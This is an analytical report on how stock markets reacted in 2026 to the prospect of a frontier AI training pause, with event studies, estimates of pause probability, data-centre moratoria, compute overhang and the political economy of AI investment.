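No bank or economic institute appears to have published an estimate of what a frontier pause would cost. The nearest comparisons are scenarios in which the AI boom ends for some other reason. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, thinks the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 could fall by as much as 50% if AI spending does not pay off, according to NDTV. Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* summarises a scenario by the research firm Citrini in which AI succeeds but puts people out of work, and share prices fall because those people spend less. Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* reports that the OECD modelled an AI crash combined with high energy prices.

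| Forecaster | What happens | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| McCluskey | Two-year international pause, then regulation | S&P 500 falls 27.8%, or 17.6% after a year |
| Slok | AI spending does not pay off | Nasdaq 100 falls by up to 50% |
| Citrini | AI replaces workers, with no pause | S&P 500 falls 38%; unemployment reaches 10.2% |
| Capital Economics | S&P 500 falls 20% | US output falls about 1% |
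| OECD | AI crash and high energy prices | World growth falls 0.7 points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |

McCluskey's figure is not extreme compared with these outcomes. A pause would do less harm than the worst of them because inference customers would keep paying and investors would expect some of the lost growth to return.

These losses would occur only if a pause happened. The chance of an international pause before 2029 is perhaps 2–5%, so the prospect of a lasting 11–16% fall should lower the index by only about 0.2–0.8% today. An American pause is more likely, at 5–12%, but McCluskey's model doesn't cover one. Nvidia might lose less than in an international pause because it could sell more chips abroad, while Anthropic and OpenAI might lose more because foreign rivals could keep improving their models.

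## What did markets do when a slowdown looked more likely?

Chipmakers' shares fell sharply both times in autumn 2026, in September and November, when investors thought slower AI development had become more likely. Shares in the companies that buy the chips did much better, and some rose in September. Chipmakers' shares fell much further in November, but that time investors feared limits on data centres more than a pause on training. These price moves are good evidence of who would lose from a slowdown, but not of how likely a pause is.

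### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a share price. The researcher first measures how the share usually moves with the wider market, often over the previous year, and uses that pattern to predict its return on the day of the news. The difference between the actual and predicted returns is the abnormal return:

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *βM*)

Here *R* is the share's return that day and *M* is the market's. *β* is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and *α* is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move.

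Suppose chip shares usually move twice as far as the market and *α* is close to zero. On 14 September the S&P 500 fell 0.48%, so chip shares should have fallen about 1%. A fund that tracks them fell 5.3%, an abnormal return of about −4.3%. The researcher then checks whether a gap that large is unusual. If chip shares typically differed from the prediction by 2% a day, chance alone would produce a gap this large on roughly one day in 30.

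Researchers often add up abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors changed their minds. But including more days also means that more unrelated news can affect the total.

The method works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else important happens at the same time. The abnormal return also understates the effect of bad news on AI shares, because they are such a large part of the market that their fall lowers the benchmark too. Goldman Sachs estimated in April that they made up nearly 45% of the S&P 500, according to Al Mayadeen English's *AI Stock Crash Wipes $3.2trln off Wall Street in One Day* (2026).

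### 14 September: the executives' call to slow down

Investors had been hearing about AI risk for days before Dario Amodei published his first pacing essay. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), written after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, described how fears of human extinction had spread well beyond the industry by 10 September. Chip shares still rose on Friday 11 September. Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday, while American markets were closed, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed it.

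On Monday Nvidia fell 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%. But Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, so nobody can tell how much of SoftBank's fall came from the prospect of a slowdown.

The wider market hardly moved. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 0.56%. The technology sector of the S&P 500 fell 1.67%, but the communication services sector, whose largest members are Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

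Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. If AI progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop adding data centres and keep earning from the ones they had, so their spending would fall while their revenue kept rising. Luria compared this to Amazon's pullback from building warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with more cash. Nvidia, he said, would lose orders, because its revenue comes from these companies' spending.

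Investors had other reasons to sell that day. The ten-year government bond yield briefly passed 5%, oil cost more than $105 a barrel and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at about 90%. Higher rates could have hurt chipmakers, but they should also have hurt software companies. Instead, ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rallied. Investors had been selling those three for fear of competition from AI, so slower AI was good news for the companies. Cybersecurity shares rose too, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. The AI news explains this pattern better than interest rates do.

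High valuations are a better explanation for the fall in chip shares than for the fall in the market as a whole. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the standard measure of American-listed chip shares, was still up nearly 60% for the year after Monday's fall. The S&P 500 traded at 19 times its companies' expected profits, the lowest multiple since April 2025, according to The Business Times.

Many analysts doubted that companies would slow down. Luria pointed out that no lab had announced a halt to training. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown". Chuck Carlson, who runs an investment company, told Reuters he would worry once customers cancelled orders or construction deals. The Nasdaq Composite set a record in October, so most investors apparently agreed with them within weeks.

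### 5 November: the sell-off after the midterms

Share prices rose on 4 November, the day after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Dow Jones index gained more than 1,500 points, and the S&P 500 and Nasdaq each gained more than 1%. Investors were relieved to have a clear result, according to KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). ANI's *US Stock Markets Crash* (2026) reported that Amazon, Meta and Google rose partly because investors hoped restrictions on data centres would make the companies spend less. Luria had made this argument in September.

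It lasted one day. On Thursday investors decided that restrictions would hurt the whole technology sector, and all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell more than 12%, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026).

| Shares | 14 September | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% | −5.5% |
| Dow Jones | −0.3% | −3.4% |
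| Chip shares | −5.3% (iShares fund) | −12% (Philadelphia index) |
| Nvidia | −3% | −9.3% |
| AMD | −4% | −17.3% |
| Alphabet | +2% (morning) | −2.2% |
| Meta | +1.4% (morning) | −4% |
| Amazon | −1.6% (morning) | −2.2% |

Memory makers' shares fell the most, with SanDisk losing 22% and Micron and Western Digital 17% each. SanDisk and Western Digital had been among the year's best performers, so their prices depended heavily on the construction boom continuing. Caterpillar, which sells generators to data centres, lost 6.4%, while Walmart lost 1.1%.

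Tesla and SpaceX fell by 10.8% and 9.1%, partly for reasons specific to Musk's companies. Musk had spent heavily on Republican candidates, and investors feared that Democrats would target his companies. He was also planning a chip factory in Texas, which had just elected Gina Hinojosa on a promise to halt approvals of new data centres.

An event study that started on Thursday would overstate the market's loss from the election because it would miss Wednesday's rally. Over the two days, the Dow fell less than 1% from its level before the results, and the Nasdaq fell no more than about 4.6%.

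### How much money did investors lose?

Estimates of the loss on 5 November range from about $2 trillion to $3.2 trillion, mostly because they cover different groups of companies.

| Reported loss | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $3.2 trillion | S&P Composite 1500, which includes large, medium-sized and small companies |
| About $3 trillion | S&P 500 |
| $2.49 trillion | Nasdaq Composite |
| "More than $2 trillion" | The same Nasdaq fall, described loosely |
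| About $1 trillion | The seven largest technology companies |
| More than $400 billion | Nvidia |

The groups overlap, so these losses cannot be added together. Several outlets rounded the Nasdaq figure to $2.5 trillion and described it as the loss for the whole American market.

The $3.2 trillion loss was the largest in dollars since at least 2000, but shares are worth far more now than then. As a percentage, the S&P 500's fall was its worst since April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

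### What else pushed prices down in November?

Interest rates cannot explain the November fall, because bond yields dropped that day. On Friday the ten-year yield rose to 4.86% after a strong employment report, and chip shares rose as well.

Weak earnings explain a small part of the fall. Qualcomm fell 9.5% after its forecast for smartphone chip sales disappointed investors, according to NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'*. But phone chips have little to do with data centres, and one company's forecast could hardly have caused Micron's 17% fall.

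Forced and hurried selling probably explains more. HeadTopics' *US Stocks Lose $3.2 Trillion Amid AI Sell-Off After Midterm Shift* reports that hedge funds were cutting their largest positions to reduce risk, and that one analyst described investors as dumping shares indiscriminately. When many funds own the same shares, sales by one lower the value of the others' holdings and may lead them to sell too. Part of the fall tends to reverse once the selling stops. On 6 November the Philadelphia index rose 4.2%, recovering just under a third of Thursday's loss, and AMD rose about 11%.

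Analysts disagreed about the outlook after the sell-off. Charles-Henry Monchau of SYZ Group, a Swiss bank, said investors feared that AI spending had peaked. Mike O'Rourke of JonesTrading thought that profit forecasts for the whole S&P 500 "can no longer be trusted", because AI suppliers were expected to produce so much of the profit growth. But Mint (2026) reported that Jane Gibbons of Jefferies, an investment bank, had told Reuters the sell-off was "reactionary, not a fundamental reset". Technology analyst Dan Ives told Mollman that investors had behaved as if the election would end AI construction, and he was sure it would not.

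Most of them were talking about data centres. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan had called for a "full-on pause" in frontier development, but investors also faced more immediate threats. Hinojosa was about to take office in the state with the most planned data centres, and Senator-elect Annie Andrews of South Carolina had proposed a two-year ban on building new ones.

### Why chip shares kept falling

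By 20 November the Philadelphia index was about 27% below its close on 29 October. The fall and rebound of 5–6 November account for only a little over a quarter of that decline. Some of the rest may have been a delayed response to the election, but the industry had other troubles.

The most important other influence on chip shares was the upheaval at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in the scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, which Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* named as a reason for the company's difficulties. He unexpectedly returned on Monday 23 November, and the chip index jumped 14% in a day. His return moved chip shares more than the Democrats' victory had, though the odds of a pause had not changed.

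The rally soon faded. The index fell 7.9% on Tuesday. On Wednesday it was down almost 8% at one point but closed down 1.4%. AskTraders found no single cause but several pressures, including a proposal for new tariffs on 14 trading partners and the prospect of higher interest rates. S&P Global Ratings warned that it might cut Nvidia's credit rating over the way the company was run, but the warning came after the worst of Wednesday's fall.

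Nvidia closed that day at $149.30, down 29% from its price on 14 September. Between those dates the market set a record and the company lost and regained its chief executive, so the two prices alone don't show that calls for a slowdown caused the fall.

### Did investors think a pause had become 21 points more likely?

Chip shares would fall by 56% at the start of a two-year international pause, according to the investor Peter McCluskey's model. If fear of such a pause explained the whole fall on 5 November, investors must have raised its probability by

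12% ÷ 56% ≈ 21 percentage points.

If a pause would cost you $56 of every $100 you hold in shares, and you mark them down by $12, you must think a pause is about 21 percentage points more likely than before. Starting from about 8%, the chance would rise to nearly 30% overnight.

The result changes a great deal with the choice of shares.

| Day | Shares | Actual change | McCluskey's initial fall | Implied change in probability |
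|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Chip index | −12% | 56.2% | +21 points |
| 5 November | S&P 500 | −4.4% | 27.8% | +16 points |
| 5 November | Meta | −4% | 34.1% | +12 points |
| 5 November | Walmart | −1.1% | 12.0% | +9 points |
| 5 November | Alphabet and Amazon | −2.2% | 34.1% | +6 points |
| 14 September | Chip fund | −5.3% | 56.2% | +9 points |
| 14 September | S&P 500 | −0.5% | 27.8% | +2 points |
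| 14 September | Communication services | +2.8% | 34.1% | −8 points |

If fear of a pause had caused all these moves, and McCluskey were right about the losses, the figures for each day would match, because a pause can have only one probability at a time. In September they do not even have the same sign. Investors were either responding to something else or disagreeing with McCluskey about who would lose. Luria did disagree, since he expected hyperscalers to have more cash in a slowdown, while McCluskey estimates that they would lose a third of their value.

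The choice of benchmark matters as much. If chip shares usually move twice as far as the market, a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500 predicts an 8.7% fall in chip shares. Only the remaining 3.3% is abnormal, and the implied rise in probability shrinks to 6 percentage points. That estimate is probably too low, because AI fears caused much of the market's fall.

Investors had little political reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a pause by 21 percentage points. Suppose they thought a pause had a 7% chance under a Democratic Senate and a 3.5% chance under a Republican one, and before the election gave the Democrats a 70% chance of winning. The Democrats' win would then have raised their estimate from about 6% to 7%, enough to lower chip shares by only 0.6%. The Democrats won more seats than they needed for a majority, but still too few to override a veto.

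Limits on construction explain the price falls more easily than a frontier pause does. If investors expected tighter limits to reduce chipmakers' value by a quarter, and thought those limits 30 percentage points more likely after the ballot measures and the Texas result, that alone would lower chip shares by 7.5%. These inputs are guesses, but the explanation doesn't require any change in the odds of a frontier pause.

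Prices can also fall because investors demand a higher return. If they demand 10% a year, a company whose profits grow by 4% a year is worth 16.7 times next year's profit. If they demand 10.8%, it is worth 14.7 times, a fall of 12%. Investors could demand the higher return because shares in general had become riskier, without forecasting what Congress would do.

A rise of 1–4 percentage points in the odds of a pause is therefore more plausible than a rise of 21. The price data cannot narrow this range further, because no traded share loses value only if governments halt frontier training.

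### Earlier scares

The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause had no visible effect on chip shares. Nvidia rose about 2% on 29 March 2023, the day most newspapers covered the letter, roughly in line with the Nasdaq. Few of the letter's signatories had the power to slow AI development. Investors had more reason to take the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 seriously, because they came from people running companies that buy enormous numbers of chips.

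The falls in chip shares most closely resemble that of 27 January 2025, when Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a strong model that seemed to need far fewer chips. Meta rose about 2% that day, much as the hyperscalers did on the morning of 14 September. DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier, which shows how hard it can be to choose the right day for an event study. Nvidia rose 9% the next day, and within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon had announced larger spending plans. Chip shares evidently fall on news that customers may buy fewer chips, whether because of a law or a better algorithm.

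A better political comparison is the joint statement of 14 March 2000 in which President Bill Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair said that scientists everywhere should have free access to raw data on the human genome. The statement changed no law, but investors feared that companies would lose the right to patent genes, and biotechnology shares lost about $50 billion in two days. The White House then explained that patent policy had not changed. The Nasdaq had peaked four days before the statement, so the statement's longer-term effect is hard to separate from the end of the dot-com boom. Anyone studying share prices from November 2026 faces the same problem if the AI boom turns out to have peaked that October.

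Academic event studies of AI regulation are scarce, and none appears to cover a pause on frontier training. The closest is Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues' study of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted for most of April 2023. Italian companies that stood to gain most from generative AI had returns about 9% lower during the ban than companies that stood to gain least. That is a large effect for a four-week ban, but it concerns companies that use AI, and the ban blocked the use of an existing model. A pause on training would let those companies keep using the models they already have.

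### OpenAI waits and Anthropic sells

OpenAI had confidentially filed for a share sale in June 2026. In the interview published on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" to list and said the company needed to focus on safety, according to Mint's *US market crash*. OpenAI now expects to list in 2027. Waiting also lets it see how investors treat Anthropic first, a motive that Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* attributes to it. So the delay is weak evidence that fear of a pause has closed the market to AI companies.

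Anthropic's share sale is evidence against that idea. On 18 November, two weeks after the post-election rout, it priced its shares at $83, above its advertised range of $70–78. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. That valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting shares it has promised to employees and others. It raised $81.3 billion from the public sale and another $26 billion privately from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google.

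The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.25% that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls* reported that the economist Mohamed El-Erian suggested investors had sold other shares to buy Anthropic's. The fall took very roughly $900 billion off the index's value, more than eight times what Anthropic raised, so those sales could explain the whole fall only if modest selling moved prices a lot. Investors were also worried about Nvidia.

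Buyers knew that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow down. In a message on the day of the listing, he promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors may have doubted him, or thought that a slowdown shared by every company would not cost Anthropic much, but it isn't possible to tell which from the share price.

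The research firm PitchBook had valued the shares at $79 and expects 2027 to be their weakest year, when employees and early investors become free to sell. If the price falls then, anyone measuring the effect of a pause bill will also have to consider the extra supply of shares as a possible cause.

### What the prospectus tells investors about slowing down

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies list every risk they can think of before a share sale, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks any one risk is.

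Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that harm Anthropic, even if its own models were not involved, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning fits the evidence that a shocking event is the most likely route to a pause. Shareholders therefore bear a risk that Anthropic cannot remove by being careful.

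Anthropic is much less willing to slow down alone than Amodei's essays might suggest. It warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of competitors without similar limits. Thezvi concluded from a close reading that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the other pacing measures to apply to the whole industry. He also found that the company's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Amodei wants a legal limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI.

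Ten days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. According to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, the company explained that the call for a slowdown concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, not those it was already selling.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If Anthropic alone released nothing for six months, all its models would be at least six months old, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. If every developer had to pause, customers would have no newer model to switch to, and Anthropic would probably keep most of that revenue. The 80% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the danger of pausing alone, but not to the cost of a general pause.

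Shareholders who disliked a slowdown could do little to stop one. Carlson predicted in September that public investors would demand constant growth from the AI labs. But Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. Those shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing new ones.

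## Would lower investment slow AI, and would it make a pause easier or harder to pass?

Lower investment would slow AI, but only after a year or more, because most of the American data centres due to open in 2027 are already funded. It could make a pause either harder or easier to pass. A falling market gives Congress a reason to reject a pause, but companies that build less because they expect one have less to lose from it, and so less reason to oppose it. While Trump is president, the first effect is probably stronger.

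### From share prices to better models

Bad news reaches lenders within hours. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record in the sell-off of 5 November (Nishant and Valetkevitch, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). By then, CoreWeave and Nebius had lost half or more of their market value in a month. Neoclouds like these depend on new loans, so they would cut back before the hyperscalers.

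Orders for chips respond more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to 25 October, mainly because it agreed to buy memory for several years ahead. About 70% of the $390 billion is due by January 2028. If customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still owe this money unless its suppliers released it, so it would have a strong reason to lower its prices to keep selling chips. Spending on chips could therefore fall much further than the number of chips sold.

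A company that cut investment this winter would mostly lose capacity due in 2028 or later, because a data centre takes roughly one to three years to go from order to operation. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of American capacity to open in 2027, more than double the 2026 figure. Builders are already putting up the structures for 22 gigawatts of it, and most of the other 16 is financed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026).

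Developers then need months of experiments and training to turn new computing power into a better model. Suppose the hardware available for training triples each year, and better methods triple what developers can do with it (the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites). The combined gain is ninefold. If lower investment meant that hardware only doubled each year, the combined gain would be sixfold, and developers would need almost 15 months to make the progress they now make in 12. The delay would be longer if researchers also had fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better methods.

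The electricity shortage would at first soften the effect of lower investment on AI. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of electricity between 2026 and 2028, according to ANI's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc*. If a nervous developer gave up its place in the queue for a grid connection, another could take it. Investment would have to fall a long way before electricity went unused.

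### What companies have cancelled

Developers and local governments cancelled data centres in 2026, mostly for local reasons. According to figures from the firm Relae, reported in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), community opposition stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments refused seven and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five. The 16 projects represented about $64 billion of planned investment. Most of that quarter had passed before Amodei published his first pacing essay.

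Two data center pullbacks reported in November do not appear to have been responses to the sell-off. In Michigan, a developer withdrew from a $10 billion project in Delhi Township less than two weeks after its plans became public. WKAR's *Delhi Township no longer being eyed for data center project* (2026) describes an immediate local backlash, and the township board had called a special meeting to oppose the project. On the day of the sell-off, news broke that Microsoft would not expand a Texas contract with the British cloud company Nscale, an extension worth tens of billions of dollars. Kalia's *Microsoft will not expand Texas data center deal with UK's Nscale* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said Microsoft had made the decision months earlier.

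Chip orders seem to have held up. On 17 November, after both market falls, Nvidia raised its forecast for the following year. A week earlier, UBS's wealth management arm still expected AI capital expenditure to grow from $1.4 trillion in 2027 to $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Stock Sell-Off Was A ‘Positioning Reset’*. A delayed effect is still possible. If a company quietly decided in November not to start a site for 2029, it would not have cancelled anything, and Nvidia might not notice for a year.

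### How much capacity is at risk?

Estimates differ widely, mainly because some include everything a restriction could affect and others include only what it would probably delay. Goldman Sachs's estimate appears in Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026), and UBS's in CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*. The Norwegian research firm Rystad Energy published its own in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

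| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Planned US capacity in states likely to restrict data centres | About 45% |
| UBS | US capacity due in 2028 that construction pauses could put at risk | About 30% |
| Rystad Energy | Capacity delayed if Texas pauses permits until September 2027 | About 3 GW |
| Rystad Energy | Capacity delayed if the pauses last another year | More than 10 GW |
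| SemiAnalysis | Capacity that local moratoria and New York's state pause are likely to delay | 2.3 GW |

Even UBS's 30% would put less than four months of construction at risk. Rystad expects about 72 gigawatts to open in 2027 and 2028. If half of that is due in 2028, 30% of that year's capacity is about 11 gigawatts. Rystad also expects most of the capacity that pauses delay to be working by the end of 2030.

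Moratoria are likely to cause only small delays because they usually stop just new applications. Rystad finds that 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval. Michigan has 45 local moratoria, but the places they cover have almost no planned capacity, according to SemiAnalysis. Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Ordinary construction delays matter more, and already push nearly a third of the capacity that Rystad expects for 2027–28 past its planned year.

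ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) is more pessimistic and predicts a sharp slowdown in new construction from 2027. It counts 276 gigawatts still in planning. Rystad had already given little or no weight to speculative projects, so the two firms agree more than it appears from their headlines. Neither firm can count the sites that developers decide not to propose for fear of a ban.

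New rules on electricity may discourage those developers more than moratoria do. From January, Virginia will require the owners of large new sites to commit to the grid for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt centre. A developer who feared a pause on training would have to risk that money before knowing whether customers would need the capacity.

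### Rushing before a deadline

Expecting a restriction can also speed up the activity to be restricted. Hans-Werner Sinn, a German economist, argued in 2008 that climate policies could raise emissions at first if they were due to become stricter over time, an effect he called the green paradox. An oil producer who expects heavy carbon taxes in ten years does better to pump and sell the oil now.

A frontier lab that knew when training would have to stop would have a similar reason to hurry, and the reward for having the best model would be unusually large. A better model normally replaces the leading one after a few months, but the best model finished just before a two-year pause could stay ahead for two years.

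The lab could not get many extra chips in time, but it could move some of its existing ones from serving customers to research. If it split its compute evenly between the two, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2025, moving a fifth of the customers' share would give researchers 20% more. It might also cut short its safety tests to finish before the deadline. An expected pause could therefore delay a data centre, which takes years to pay for itself, and bring forward a training run, which can pay for itself in months.

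Texas has already given developers a chance to rush for permits before a moratorium. Governor Greg Abbott stopped environmental permits for data centres in September, then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa. By 16 November the state had started issuing permits again (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, so developers have about nine weeks before she can impose her moratorium. One of the first approvals was for a gas-fired power plant to serve SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data centre. A campaigner called the approvals a "bum rush" (ABC13, *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*).

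Rystad thinks some developers will apply early for stormwater permits, which would let them clear land before a new pause. That could cut the capacity delayed in Texas from 3 gigawatts to as little as 1.5. But projects that make up about half of the state's planned capacity will generate their own power, so they also need air permits, which usually take longer than nine weeks.

Companies that rush to get ahead of a restriction may also make it stricter for those left behind. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expect the late permits to increase pressure on Hinojosa to take a firm stand, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

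### Moving the work elsewhere

If Americans restrict construction, companies can build abroad. ABI Research says large training clusters are moving to remote American sites with their own power, to federal land, and to friendly regions such as Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. In October Morgan Stanley lowered its estimate of the American share of the world's computing capacity from 60% to 55% because of power shortages. A moratorium would also push companies to build abroad.

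Companies can move only so much work abroad. Morgan Stanley already assumes that 14 gigawatts of the hyperscalers' demand will shift to Asia by 2030, and it doubts that the rest of the world could take much more. Europe has too little spare power and approves projects slowly, and conflict makes the Middle East risky. An international pause on training would remove the option of moving abroad entirely. An American pause could partly remove it if Congress applied the law to American companies wherever they trained their models.

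A shortage of computing power would also benefit those who already owned it. Amazon and Microsoft shares each jumped 6% on 4 November, partly because investors thought limits on new data centres would make existing ones more valuable, according to *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater* (Kollmann, 2026). If rents rose as those investors expected, developers would have more reason to build wherever they still could. A lab can also ration customers' access to computing power to protect its research, so a fall in investment might reduce its sales more than it slowed its next model.

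### Compute overhang

A pause on training would not necessarily stop companies from adding chips to serve customers. When the pause ended, developers could train on those chips and make a sudden jump in capability. This stored-up potential is called a compute overhang. Developers who advance in small steps can study each model before they build the next, and a jump would deprive them of that chance.

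Suppose the computing power available for a single training run triples each year. After a two-year pause that did not affect construction, the first new run could be nine times as large as the last one before the pause. If fear of the pause had slowed growth to a doubling each year, the first new run could be only four times as large. Expecting a pause can therefore make it safer to end. Better methods would enlarge the jump in both cases, unless the pause also restricted research.

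AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, asked whether other technologies had shown overhangs, and its short answer was "No". One reader suggested that AI might be different because most technologies are held back by the need for research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The historical record would be more reassuring if it included technologies that relied on equipment other customers kept buying.

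With the same yearly tripling, a six-month pause would allow a first training run only 1.7 times as large as the last one before the pause. After a pause of several years, the jump would be much bigger, and a government might be afraid to allow it. But each extension of the pause would make the eventual jump bigger.

### Does AI wealth protect the industry?

The more Americans depend on AI for their pensions, savings and income, the more voters a pause would hurt. The economist Allison Schrager told CBS News that "our economy is leveraged on this idea that AI will make us rich". Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS that extra spending by households whose shares have risen is adding about 0.5% to economic growth in 2026.

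Governments depend on AI profits too. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion after tax in the three months to 25 October. If it pays about 15% of its pre-tax profit in tax, governments will receive more than $11 billion from that quarter alone. Anthropic's share sale has since given new investors a stake in frontier development, including people who will own the shares through funds without having chosen them. Barnett expects governments to become more dependent on AI, which would make a pause harder to pass each year.

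Market falls have changed American policy before. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down a bank rescue, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9% that day. Four days later the House passed an amended version. In April 2025 Trump suspended most of his new tariffs for 90 days, a week after announcing them. By then shares had plunged and government bonds were falling too. In both cases politicians could see which decision had upset investors and could quickly reverse it. The same would be true of a pause on the day Congress passed it.

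Politicians don't always give way to investors. After the November sell-off, a CNN interviewer told Hinojosa that AI investors were worried about her victory, but she kept to her promise of a moratorium. The interviewer also cited a poll showing that voters in her race opposed data centres in their own communities by 75% to 25%. The White House did more to reassure investors. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the next morning that there was "plenty of room for data center growth to continue".

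She was in an easier position than a senator voting on a national pause would be. She had just won an election on the promise, and shareholders in other states could not vote against her. A senator who voted for a pause would risk being blamed for losses in almost every retirement account in the country.

### Would a crash make limits easier?

A crash could weaken the industry's political influence. Companies whose shares had collapsed would have less to spend on campaigns, and fewer people would believe their promises of growth. Congress often regulates an industry after its investors have lost money. It created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, after the Wall Street crash, and tightened accounting rules in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron.

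Those laws dealt with the behaviour that voters blamed for their losses. If AI shares crashed because profits disappointed, voters would probably blame reckless spending and misleading promises, and Congress might respond with financial rules that did not stop training. A pause might seem less urgent, since labs that could not raise money would be building less powerful models anyway. Rising unemployment would also make legislators reluctant to halt construction.

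A crash in AI investment caused by a serious AI accident would be more useful to supporters of a pause. Voters would be angry about the technology itself, and companies would have lost money just when they needed to defend the technology.

### How beliefs about a pause can affect its chances

If investors expect a pause, AI share prices fall before it happens. If an index of AI shares would trade at 100 with no chance of a pause and at 80 with a pause certain, it should trade at about 90 when investors think a pause is as likely as not. Passing the pause would then lower the index by a further 10 points instead of 20, and supporters could argue that investors had already absorbed half the loss.

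The argument is flawed because the index would rise from 90 back to 100 if Congress rejected the pause. Adopting the pause would therefore leave the index 20 points lower than rejecting it, whatever investors had expected. Legislators might still find a pause easier to pass, because voters tend to notice a fall in their savings more than a gain they never received.

Companies that expect a pause can reduce what it would cost them by changing what they build. A company that never built a training site has no idle site to pay for when the pause begins. A lender that made a smaller loan, or a lab that signed a shorter contract for compute, also loses less. Expecting a pause can therefore help bring it about, because fewer companies would lose heavily from it and lobby against it.

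Suppose, for example, that an accident raises the chance of a pause from 8% to 18%. If certainty of a pause would lower the index by 20%, the extra 10 percentage points lower it by 2%. Suppose also that each 1% fall in the index changes the chance of a pause by 2 percentage points. The chance rises if the fall mainly leads companies to reduce their stake in AI, and drops if it mainly frightens legislators. Each change in the chance of a pause then moves the index again.

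| Stage | Chance of a pause if falls help it | Chance of a pause if falls hinder it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 8% | 8% |
| Just after the accident | 18% | 18% |
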